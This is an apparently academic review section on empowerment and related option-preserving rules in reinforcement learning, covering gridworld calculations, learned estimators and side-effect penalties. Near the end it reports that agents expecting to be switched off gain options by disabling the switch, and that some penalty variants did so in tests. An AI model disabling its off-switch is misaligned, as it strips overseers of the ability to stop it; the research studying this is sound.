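In a maze without noise, a junction has higher empowerment than a dead end because the agent can reach more cells from it. If moves often fail, the order can reverse, because an outcome adds to empowerment only to the extent that the agent can reliably bring it about. Two outcomes that look the same to the agent count as one.

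### When a dead end beats a crossing

Suppose an agent stands at a crossing with four exits and has one action for each. An action takes the agent through the chosen exit half of the time. Otherwise the agent leaves by one of the other three exits at random, each with a probability of 1/6. It does best to use the four actions equally often, which makes the exits equally likely, so the entropy of the end state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The uncertainty that remains when the action is known is

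$$\tfrac12\log_2 2 + 3\cdot\tfrac16\log_2 6 = 1.79 \text{ bits}$$

The crossing therefore scores 2 − 1.79, or about 0.21 bits. A dead end where the agent can reliably stay or step back scores 1 bit, nearly five times as much.

If the actions succeed with probability p, the score of the crossing is

$$\mathfrak{E}(p) = 2 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{3}$$

The crossing scores higher than the dead end only if actions succeed more than about 81 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent, the crossing's score is zero because the chance of each result is the same whichever action the agent chooses. Below 25 per cent, the score rises again because empowerment depends on how much the result reveals about the action, whether or not the action succeeded. If the agent never leaves by the exit it chose, the score reaches 0.42 bits, since the result rules out one of the four actions.

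Randomness that the agent only sees does not lower its empowerment. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) added two randomly moving objects to a grid of four rooms. The agent could see the objects, but they could not affect it, and it reached the same empowerment with and without them.

In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani studied a neighbour that could affect the agent. The two were discs that moved on an open plane and bounced off each other if they met. The agent chose its moves greedily by four-step scores, while the other disc started out heading towards it. When the other disc kept to a straight line, as the agent's model predicted, most of the agent's paths ended in a collision. When it turned at random, only three did. Hitting a predictable neighbour changes where the agent ends up, but the agent can still predict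 the result of each action.

### Why fixing a sequence in advance understates control

Suppose an agent steps onto a turntable that stops facing north or south at random, and then steps forwards or backwards. If the agent fixes both actions in advance, it is equally likely to end up north or south whatever it chooses, so its open-loop score is zero. If it can see which way it is facing before the second action, it can choose where it ends up, so its closed-loop score is 1 bit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example with rewards, in which the best fixed plan earns 20 and an agent that sees where its first move took it can always earn 30.

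Gregor and colleagues built a grid in which this difference determines which region scores higher. A narrow corridor in the top left leads to an open square with cells coloured like a chessboard. The only safe actions are left and right on one colour, and up and down on the other. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to the top-left corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe action sometimes leaves the agent where it was, which is harmless if the agent notices that it hasn't moved.

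An agent that follows a fixed sequence doesn't notice when a move fails, so it soon loses track of the colour it is on. Suppose safe moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. The agent knows the colour of its starting cell, so its first move can be safe. That move takes it to the other colour with a probability of 0.8, so its best second move has the same probability of being safe, as does each later one. A fixed sequence of six moves therefore avoids the trap with a probability of at most 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, while an agent that looks before each move always avoids it.

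Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate exact open-loop scores for every cell at horizons of one to six steps. Scores in the square were low and fell as the sequences became longer, so an agent guided by them would stay in the corridor. Unlike in Jung and colleagues' three-state example, the agent can't avoid the trap by choosing its sequences well, because no long sequence is safe in the square.

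The researchers also trained a closed-loop agent, whose skills took account of its current cell, and it learned to travel to different places in the square. They argue that closed-loop empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps. Strictly, the number of reachable places grows quadratically, and empowerment in bits is the logarithm of that number. They conclude that a closed-loop agent would prefer the centre of the square. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested whether the agent could learn to use the square, not whether it would choose the square over the corridor.

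Gregor and colleagues then compared the two kinds of control in ordinary grids, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. Both agents learned by the same method, but the open-loop agent received only the starting and final states. The table gives the approximate number of different states each could reach.

| Grid | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
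| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The closed-loop agent could reach about twice as many states as the open-loop agent in the smallest grid and nearly ten times as many in the largest. Extra steps helped the open-loop agent little, because each step also added noise that it could not correct.

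Feedback did not fully remove the effect of noise. In the largest grid without noise, an agent trained by the same method could reach about 403 states in 25 steps, compared with 46 here. One reason is that the agent can't correct the push that follows its last move. All these numbers are learned estimates, so they partly reflect how well each agent learned.

In noisy grids, the choice between open-loop and closed-loop scores can change both the scores and the ranking of places. These results contradict what Salge and colleagues expected in their 2013 survey, that feedback would make little difference. The choice does not affect the earlier mazes and box worlds because they had no noise.

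### Two rooms, one with unreliable directions

Anthony and colleagues tested whether noise would change a choice between two otherwise similar rooms. They repeated their experiment with the player on top of a wall, using the same settings, except that each run had a 50 per cent chance that in the eastern room north would lead south, south would lead east, east would lead west and west would lead north.

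The table compares the soft-horizon player with the simple mobility rule.

| Where the chosen plan leads | Soft horizon, no noise | Soft horizon, possible rotation | Mobility, no noise | Mobility, possible rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern room | 51.8% | 0% | 32.4% | 25.5% |
| Western room | 48.2% | 100% | 33.4% | 39.0% |
| Stays on the wall | 0% | 0% | 34.2% | 35.5% |

The soft-horizon player switched entirely to the western room, where it had more control. The mobility rule still chose the unreliable eastern room a quarter of the time, down about seven percentage points. Anthony and colleagues describe its choices as not significantly changed, but the drop is larger than chance would usually produce in 1,000 runs.

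The rotation hardly affects mobility because, within any one run, the four actions still lead to four different cells. But the player doesn't know which action leads where. In the middle of the eastern room, each action has two equally likely results, so the one-step score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, compared with 2 bits in the western room. The player can achieve that 1 bit by using only north and east. North moves it north or south, and east moves it east or west, so its final cell always shows which action it chose.

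Even a small difference, if consistent, would have produced the unanimous choice of the western room, because the player always keeps the plan with the highest forecast.

The rotation also stays the same throughout a run, so a player that watched the result of its first move in the eastern room would know how the directions worked and could then steer as well there as in the western room. An open-loop score does not account for this learning. With a closed-loop score and a longer horizon, the player would lose only a step or two of reach by going east, so its preference for the western room should be much weaker.

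### A box that the agent cannot sense

In all of these examples, the agent perceives its final state in full. A change its sensor doesn't register would add no outcomes. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues repeated their box calculations for an agent that sensed only its own position. The scores around a fixed box did not change, because the box never moves. Around a pushable box, the five-step score became 5.93 bits everywhere, as in an empty grid. An agent that sensed the box had scored up to 7.79 bits.

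Their grid had no walls, but a closed 5 × 5 room shows what this means for pushes the agent can't undo. Suppose it contains one pushable box, and the agent has a "stay" action and a long horizon. If the box is in the middle, the agent can eventually push it to any of the 25 cells and stand in any of the other 24, which makes 600 outcomes. If the box is against a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, and if it is in a corner, the agent can't move it at all. The table gives the number of outcomes, with scores in bits in brackets.

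| What the agent senses | Box in the middle | Box against a wall | Box in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own position and the box's | 600 (9.23) | 120 (6.91) | 24 (4.58) |
| Its own position only | 25 (4.64) | 25 (4.64) | 24 (4.58) |

Pushing the box against a wall lowers the agent's empowerment by 2.32 bits if it senses the box and by nothing if it doesn't. An agent that senses only its own position therefore has no reason to avoid the push, however far ahead it looks. Pushing the box into the corner lowers such an agent's empowerment by 0.06 bits, but only because the agent can no longer stand there.

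A bad push noticeably lowers this agent's score if the box blocks the agent's own path. For example, if the box gets stuck in the only doorway, the agent can no longer reach any cell on the other side. An agent that senses only its position may therefore keep its routes open while losing control over objects.

### Partial views and wrong maps

The table for the closed room assumes that whoever calculates the scores knows where the box starts and how it moves. An agent that calculates its own scores has to rely on what it knows. Salge and colleagues give a general rule in their survey. Let K be the agent's partial information about the state of the world, and R the full state. Then

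$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

where the left-hand term is the score of an agent with no information about the current state, and the other two are averages over situations. In the room with unreliable directions, for example, the one-step score is 2 bits for a player that knows whether the directions are rotated and 1 bit for one that doesn't. Capdepuy attributes the gain from such knowledge to two causes: the agent can better distinguish the effects of its actions, and it can choose actions that suit the situation.

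An agent can sometimes recover missing information from its own history. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues had a Sony robot dog tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds and measure the distance to whatever was in front of it. They sometimes placed a book there. They then used an evolutionary search to find a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's actions and sensor readings, that maximized the robot's empowerment. When knowing whether the book was there significantly increased empowerment, the search tended to find a memory that captured nearly all of the gain and so acted as an indirect sensor for the book.

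The agent can use memory to detect a hidden fact only if that fact changes what the agent senses after it acts. In the open grid from 2005, an unseen pushable box never affects where the agent can go, so the agent could not detect it with any amount of memory.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested an agent with a partial view in a 5 × 5 grid. Two food sources lay in opposite corners, eight steps apart. The agent lost one unit of energy at each step, could gain 15 by reaching a source that held food, and could no longer move once its energy ran out. It could see whether a source held food only when it stood there, and otherwise estimated the probability that it did. With a five-step horizon, the agent went to one source and explored only the area around it.

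Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the horizon, which was too short for the agent to take the other source into account. They did not try ten steps because of the computation required. Their score was also open-loop, meaning it projected the agent's estimates forwards without using anything the agent might observe on the way. It therefore left out the benefit of checking one source and going to the other if the first was empty. They varied neither the horizon nor the use of observations, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

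*The Journey is the Reward* (2019) proposes a version of empowerment that counts two sequences of states as different even if they end in the same state, and recommends it for worlds that the agent can't fully observe. A box seen on the way would then contribute to the agent's score even if it was out of sight at the end.

If the agent's model of the world is wrong, it may avoid safe places or enter unsafe ones. In their study of the two discs, Salge and colleagues point out that the score depends on how well the agent's model predicts its neighbour, not on how predictable the neighbour really is. Likewise, an agent with a poor model of a room can't tell its own ignorance from real randomness, so it stays away and never learns that the room is safe. The researchers speculate that a longer horizon could help, because learning about an unfamiliar neighbour would increase the agent's control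 later.

Trusting a wrong map is more dangerous near a trap. In the hatch example, an agent with a four-step horizon drops into the room below only if a ladder leads back up. If its map shows a ladder that doesn't exist, the agent will drop through the hatch and get stuck there.

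## Do agents that learn from experience show the same behaviour?

In nearly all the grid studies, the program that calculated empowerment had a complete and correct copy of the world's rules. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate its empowerment from the moves it has seen. Learned estimates reproduce the main pattern of the exact maps, with high scores at junctions and in the middle of rooms and low scores in dead ends. Some agents that follow these estimates go to well-connected places, but there is much less evidence about traps. Learning also adds a problem, because an agent can mistake an unfamiliar place for one where it has no control.

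### A lower bound that an agent can learn

The exact calculation needs the probability of every end state after every action sequence. A learning agent doesn't know these probabilities, and even if it did, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would be too slow in a large world. Mohamed and Rezende avoided both problems in 2015. Their method uses a neural network called the decoder to guess which actions the agent took between a starting state and an end state, rather than predicting where actions lead.

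The agent draws the action sequences it tries from a distribution ω, called the source. For any source and any decoder q,

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A^n \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A^n \mid s, S_{t+n})\big]$$

The entropy on the right is the uncertainty about the actions before the end state is known. The expectation, which is negative or zero, subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the decoder's guess. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are correct, and a worse decoder gives a lower value on the right. The agent can estimate the right-hand side by acting and recording where it ends up.

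Suppose four actions lead reliably to four different cells, so the true score is 2 bits. A decoder that always gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 yields 2 + log₂ 0.9, or 1.85 bits. An untrained decoder that gives every action a probability of 0.25 yields 2 + log₂ 0.25, or 0 bits, the same score as an inescapable state.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the starting state, the actions and the end state.
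2. The decoder learns to give a higher probability to the actions the agent actually took.
3. The source shifts towards sequences that the decoder identifies reliably.

For a fixed decoder, the best source and the resulting score have a simple form:

$$\omega^{*}(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad \hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$$

Here u(s, a) is the average of ln q for the sequence a, and β sets how strongly the source favours identifiable sequences. Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all sequences, and calculating it directly would again take exponential time. Mohamed and Rezende therefore trained another network to approximate ln Z(s), and this network can score any state in one pass.

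They first checked the method in three small worlds with at most 400 states. The networks received only images of 20 × 20 pixels, while the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm was given the full rules. Both methods gave the highest scores to the centre of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room and the areas near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation between the networks' estimates and the exact scores was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. If R² here measures direct agreement, the estimates ranked the cells almost perfectly but differed slightly from the exact scores in size, which does not change a greedy agent's choices.

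### Maps and behaviour in the 2015 worlds

Mohamed and Rezende then applied the method, with a five-step horizon, to worlds that change or contain objects. They present some results as maps of the scores and others as paths of an agent that chose each move greedily.

| World | Kind of result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Room with a fixed box | Map | Low scores around the box |
| Room with one movable box or a row of four | Map | High scores near the boxes |
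| Two rooms with a key and a door | Map | Peak around the key, then close to the door once the agent has the key |
| Corridor with flowing lava | Behaviour | The agent builds a brick wall that stops the lava |
| Maze that fills with lava | Behaviour | The agent walls off a corridor and stays safe |
| Open surface with a predator | Behaviour | The agent moves away from the predator |

The box maps match the earlier exact calculations. The box was visible in the image, so nobody had to decide whether to include it in the state. But the researchers report no run in which the agent pushed a box, and the maps alone do not show whether it would have avoided a deadlock. The key map also does not show that an agent would fetch the key from far away. With a five-step horizon, a greedy agent on the other side of a large room would probably find no difference in score to guide it towards the key.

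The lava maze gives the best evidence that a learned score can protect an agent's options. Lava spreads from a source at the bottom until it fills the maze, and it resets the agent on contact. The agent can save itself only by building a wall at the entrance to a corridor. At each step, the agent estimated the score that would follow each of its nine actions and took the best one, and it built the wall in time. The wall cut it off from the rest of the maze, which the lava was about to fill anyway. Mohamed and Rezende show example runs but give no success rates.

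Capture by the predator is temporary, unlike capture by the ghosts in the Pac-Man experiment. A captured agent reappears at a random place, whatever it did beforehand, so all the action sequences that end in capture have much the same results and add little to the score. The agent can learn to flee from a momentary loss of control, so its escape is not evidence that it would recognise a permanent trap.

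### Using skills to estimate the score

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues replaced fixed action sequences with skills that react to what the agent observes. Their algorithm is called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains one policy to carry out skills and a second to reach places where the agent has many distinguishable skills. The second policy seeks potential empowerment, and the skills provide an estimate of it. Training repeats five steps:

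1. The second policy controls the agent for a fixed time, 100 steps in the experiments, and the program records the state s₀ that it reaches.
2. The program draws a skill z at random, and the skill policy carries it out for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to identify the skill from a starting state and a later state.
4. The skill policy earns a reward when the classifier identifies its skill, so the skills learn to lead to recognisably different states.
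5. The program averages the values of eight random skills from a state and uses the result as that state's score. The second policy learns to seek high scores.

The reward in step 4 is

$$r = \log \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}$$

where q is the classifier's probability for the correct skill, p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill and s₊ is the later state. This is the 2015 bound again, with skills in place of action sequences. The delay between s₀ and s₊ is random, with an average of 100 steps in the simulated robot tasks and 20 in the game Crafter, so the experimenters still choose how far ahead the score looks.

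Switching between the policies within an episode lets the agent practise skills in the places it has learned to reach. For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the original starting state without switching. The agent still learned useful skills there, but the second policy no longer reached the centre of an arena or, in another task, a set of blocks.

### What counts as an outcome

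Ji and colleagues chose which variables the classifier could use, and therefore which changes counted as outcomes. The policies still received all the observations.

| World | Variables that count | Where the second policy goes |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot and ball in a closed arena | All 42 variables | The middle of the arena |
| The same arena ("AntSoccer") | The ball's position | The ball |
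| Robot gripper and three blocks | The blocks' positions | Behind the blocks |
| Crafter, a survival game | The agent's inventory | Towards materials, which it collects and makes into tools |

The first two rows use the same robot and arena. When the experimenter counts all variables, the robot goes to the middle, as an empowerment-seeking agent does in an empty room. When only the ball is counted, the robot goes to the ball, and its skills then kick and dribble it in different directions. The preference for central places therefore depends on which outcomes the experimenter counts.

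In Crafter the agent has 17 actions, including gathering, crafting, fighting and eating. Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the score because an agent could otherwise gain control by, for example, learning to lower its own health. The only outcomes left are the contents of the inventory, so the agent has to collect things, and some of its resource gathering is unsurprising. The agent also built shelters from plants and crafting tables, and avoided or killed enemies. Some of the building may be a by-product of the score, because placing an object also changes the inventory. The researchers show selected examples from all five training runs but don't report how often the agent built a shelter.

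After a billion steps of training, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result the paper cites for an agent that explored without outside rewards was about 5.5. The paper describes the amount of training as equal, but its count leaves out the simulator steps used to try new skills from copied states, which add 0.9 steps for each one counted. A variant with a different skill reward unlocked more than nine achievements even though its values no longer estimated empowerment, so the number of achievements is a poor guide to how well an agent maximises its empowerment.

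### Comparison with earlier methods

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with the 2015 variational method and with LatentGCE, a later method that learns a simplified linear model of how actions affect the future. In the arena, the 2015 method trained unstably and the robot hardly moved. The robot also hardly moved with LatentGCE when all variables counted. When only the ball counted, the robot sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the robot should have less control over it. With both methods, the gripper disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them.

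LatentGCE got the ball into a corner, which resembles a Sokoban deadlock, while supposedly maximising control over the ball. SEE brought the robot to the ball and kept it close, but its skills then kicked the ball away. The researchers do not report how often the ball ended up in a corner.

The comparison tests more than the quality of the estimates, because both older methods score fixed action sequences (30 steps for the 2015 method and 100 for LatentGCE), while SEE's skills can adjust to what happens along the way. Ji and colleagues also had to write much of the older methods' code themselves because no complete versions were public.

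### Maze maps from recorded movements

An agent may also have recordings of earlier movements and no chance to experiment. Garg and colleagues estimate empowerment from such data alone. Their program learns 50 skills together with the discounted occupancy of each, which obeys a recursion:

$$M_z(x \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_{x,s} + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_z(x \mid s')$$

Here M is the probability that the agent stops in state x if it takes action a in state s and then follows skill z, and δ is 1 if x = s and 0 otherwise. The agent either stops at once, in s, or continues from the next state s′. Each recorded move gives one example of s′, so the program can join pieces of different recordings. If one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C, the program can learn that a skill could take the agent from A to C.

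The program then adjusts the skills to make their occupancies easier to tell apart, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. A state's score is the mutual information between the skill and the future state, which can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. The researchers add a little noise to every action. Without it, 50 paths that never met would receive the highest possible score even if they ran side by side.

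This method produced the maze map described earlier, with peaks at the two corridor junctions, from recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. In a second maze, with one-way teleporters, the scores dropped sharply at the teleporter entrances, where the agent can't control which exit it will reach. That maze also has a real trap, a walled-off pocket that an agent can enter only by an unlucky teleport and can never leave. Garg and colleagues left the pocket out of the goals in their later tests and do not discuss its score. The random exits alone could explain the low scores at the entrances.

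For the robot and ball, the researchers made one map with the ball away from the centre of the arena and another with it in a corner. Both maps peak around the ball, where the robot can choose to approach it, dribble it or walk away. So when the ball is in the corner, the robot's best position is beside it, even though corners score low in an ordinary maze. Each map is drawn for one ball position, so it ranks only the robot's positions. The researchers don't report how the scores compare between the two ball positions, which would be needed to tell whether the robot should avoid kicking the ball into the corner.

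In one recording of a robot's movements, the score rose as the robot approached a ball, dropped sharply when it kicked the ball away, and rose again as it walked back. An agent that only sought high scores might therefore stand beside the ball and never kick it. In another recording, a robot arm picked up a block, and the score fell while the block was in the air because the gripper had to stay closed to keep control of it.

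### Whether the scores help with later tasks

Garg and colleagues expected that an exploring agent would stay in good places if it were simply rewarded for high scores. They therefore trained a network to predict the highest score anywhere along an episode's path, including the part already travelled, so that the agent gains by visiting a junction and loses nothing by moving on.

They added this prediction as a bonus for agents that had to find specified goals, and faded it out halfway through training. The bonus improved learning in five of the nine combinations of task and recorded data and made little difference in the other four. These five included two of the three datasets for the robot maze and one of the two for the teleporter maze. For each combination, the researchers tried several strengths of the bonus and reported the best result, which probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

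The agents that Schneider and colleagues first trained to seek high scores learned to reach goal cells faster. The researchers calculated the scores exactly, so these agents learned only how to behave. They tested the simplest learning algorithms on every possible goal cell, in 835 runs per algorithm. The advantage was smaller with more advanced algorithms, and one of them, PPO, showed no clear improvement. With a simple algorithm, the advantage persisted in a grid where 20 per cent of moves went sideways.

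The comparison starts after the first stage, which took up to 16 million steps, as many as the second. The first stage therefore saves time only if the agent can reuse what it learned there for several goals.

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) also had to estimate the reward. Their agent saw only the 7 × 7 area in front of it. One network predicted the agent's next view from its current view alone, and another used both the current view and the agent's action. The reward was how much better the second network predicted the next view. This reward measures the influence of the actions the agent actually takes, and the researchers need three assumptions to connect it to empowerment.

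They compared this agent with a curious agent, which earned rewards for unfamiliar views, and with one rewarded only for reaching the goal. The table gives the average number of steps before each agent learned the task.

| Task | Goal reward only | With curiosity | With estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three connected rooms | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
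| Corridor with a key behind a door | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The estimated influence helped greatly in the three rooms, though less than curiosity did. It gave the best result in the corridor, by a small margin. In the world with one key and one locked door, the differences among the three agents were not statistically significant.

### How estimation error can create or hide a trap

An agent in *From Curiosity to Competence* mistook most of its gridworld for a trap. It started in the corner of a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode, and it could leave the corner only through a narrow gap. It learned the rules by counting what followed each action and calculated one-step scores from the counts. In tests of 10,000 steps, it stayed in its starting state and so never fell into the lava.

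The agent's initial assumptions probably explain this. Before it had tried anything in a cell, its model predicted the same range of possible results for all three actions. The cell therefore scored 0 bits, the same as an inescapable state, while a familiar cell could score up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The agent could not tell unexplored floor from lava by its scores, and it had no reason to find out which was which.

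A second agent, which learned its own description of the world from images, explored the whole corner room but never got through the gap. In simpler grids without randomness, it settled far from walls and lava or near its starting point, which the researchers call a "comfort zone". In grids where walls or balls appeared or moved at random, it kept moving to maintain its influence.

The researchers also rewarded the counting agent for improving its model. It then explored most of the grid and found more new states per death than it did with either reward alone. An agent rewarded only for improving its model explored even more thoroughly, but it kept testing the ice and often slid into the lava.

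Recorded data can create a false trap too. In one of Garg and colleagues' datasets, nearly all the recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling it. When the researchers set the penalty for departing from recorded actions ten times higher than usual, all the skills dribbled there, so the program could no longer tell them apart. The map then showed a hole at the ball instead of a peak. The researchers could recognise this as an error because they knew what to expect, but the world was too large for them to calculate the true scores.

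Other errors raise the scores of places where the agent has little control. When Garg and colleagues adapted an older skill-based method to recorded data, the method gave nearly every position in the maze the highest possible score, so dead ends scored as high as junctions. Ji and colleagues found that a more flexible classifier could learn to recognise skills from tiny movements. In the arena where all variables counted, this raised the estimated empowerment, but the robot ended up far from the centre. When only the ball counted, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version.

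Too little data can have the same effect. Suppose an agent is at a crossing and leaves by one of four exits at random, whichever action it takes. Its true empowerment there is zero. If it tries each of four actions once and assumes that each action always leads to the same exit, it will estimate zero only if all four trials end at one exit, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Otherwise, it will estimate at least 1 bit.

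More experience can correct an overestimate, because the agent is drawn to high-scoring states and sees what happens there, but an underestimate may persist because the agent stays away and collects no new data. Near a real trap, however, an overestimate is more dangerous, since the agent may discover the error only after it has gone in.

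## How do other rules for keeping options open behave in similar worlds?

An empowerment score measures what an agent can do from a state, without comparing it to what the agent could do before. Other researchers have designed rules that make this comparison, mostly to stop an agent from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. Several of them used the same small box-pushing world.

### A box between the agent and its goal

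*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test worlds in which the agent sees one reward and the researchers also grade it by a hidden score. In one, inspired by Sokoban, a box blocks the way to a goal cell. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses one at each step. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, while a longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall.

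*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, reports that the short route earns 45 points but a hidden score of 35, while the longer one earns 43 on both counts. Keeping the box where it can be moved back therefore takes only two extra steps. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect the visible reward and ignored whether anyone could move the box back.

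### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

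The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It fails in the box world because neither push can be fully undone. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes receive the maximum penalty, so no value of β makes the longer one worthwhile.

Relative reachability instead looks at every state the agent might want to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the largest expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps the journey takes. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

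$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

With γᵣ = 1, the rule penalizes an action only for making states permanently unreachable, however far away those states are. With γᵣ = 0.99, it also penalizes making states take longer to reach. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways.

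Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results of 20 runs. On a scale where the corner route scores 0 and the longer route scores 1, agents with no penalty or the simple penalty scored 0, and those with relative reachability scored close to 1. However, they tried eight values of the penalty weight β and kept the one with the best hidden score. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable weight exists, but it doesn't show that a designer would find it without the hidden score.

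The choice of baseline also matters. In another of their worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because some states become unreachable once the customer eats the sushi. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent that maximises empowerment to interfere too, and they did not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this.

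### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by the goals an agent could still pursue. They give it a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could expect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing (∅):

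$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The auxiliary rewards don't have to be designed around boxes. Turner and colleagues drew 30 of them at random, and their agent still kept the box out of the corner, while an ordinary learning agent pushed it in. Even five random rewards were enough. Every variant of the method passed this test, and so did relative reachability, so the box world can't show which penalty is best.

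The horizon matters here too, and the best discount factor was about 0.996. With much lower values, the agent's immediate surroundings dominated the auxiliary values, so even ordinary steps incurred a large penalty. The weight λ also has a limit, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty fraction is then 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal. It preserved its options without using them, as did the empowerment-seeking agent that left the box in the doorway.

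This penalty applies to gains as well as losses, unlike the basic form of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent that expects somebody to switch it off would gain options by disabling the switch. In their test, versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full method did not. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar difference, but warn that penalising gains can also hinder useful changes.

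The designer must still choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can keep an error rate within a chosen limit. It also replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Learning which moves can be undone

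These penalties require many reachabilities or values. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, ask only whether the agent can undo an action. They define the reversibility of action a in state s as the best chance of returning to s within K steps:

$$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\; P_{\pi}\big(s \text{ recurs within } K \text{ steps} \mid s, a\big)$$

The agent estimates whether a change can be undone from the order of events. It trains a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same stretch of experience came first. If a glass is always whole before it is broken, the network can predict the order with confidence, which suggests that the change is irreversible. If a ball goes up and down repeatedly, the network can do no better than chance. One version of the method penalises changes that seem irreversible, and a stricter one rejects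 actions that would cause them, so the agent has to choose again.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) reports a test of the penalty on 1,000 Sokoban levels. Adding it to IMPALA, a standard learning agent, improved learning. The agent got stuck less often and came to solve all the levels consistently. Only about 1 per cent of actions were irreversible, but roughly half of the levels required at least one. To solve every level, the agent therefore had to make some permanent pushes, which the penalty discourages but doesn't forbid.

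Long detours are difficult for this method. In one example, the player can undo a seemingly permanent push against a wall, but doing so takes 17 moves. The theory guarantees that the estimated reversibility of such a push is at least ρᴷ/2, where K is the number of moves needed to undo it and ρ is the smallest probability with which the agent chooses any action. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, too small to distinguish the push from a permanent one. The trained network's estimates were much better than this guarantee and closely matched the true values.

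A perfect estimate would still not solve the box world, because the agent can't exactly undo either push. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using a fixed time window and the same threshold in all situations. It proposes a running estimate with an adjustable number of steps K, and a rollback operation for undoing bad steps.

### Protecting old options and seeking new ones

A penalty protects options the agent already had, or would have had if it had done nothing, whereas empowerment rewards the agent for finding more. An agent with only a penalty and no task can stay in a dead end forever because doing nothing incurs no penalty, while an empowerment-seeking agent with a suitable horizon would leave.

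The key world of Ji and colleagues shows the same difference. Their agent fetched the key because holding it let the agent reach more of the grid. Relative reachability would not reward this, and attainable utility preservation would even penalise it, because the key changes which rewards the agent can obtain.

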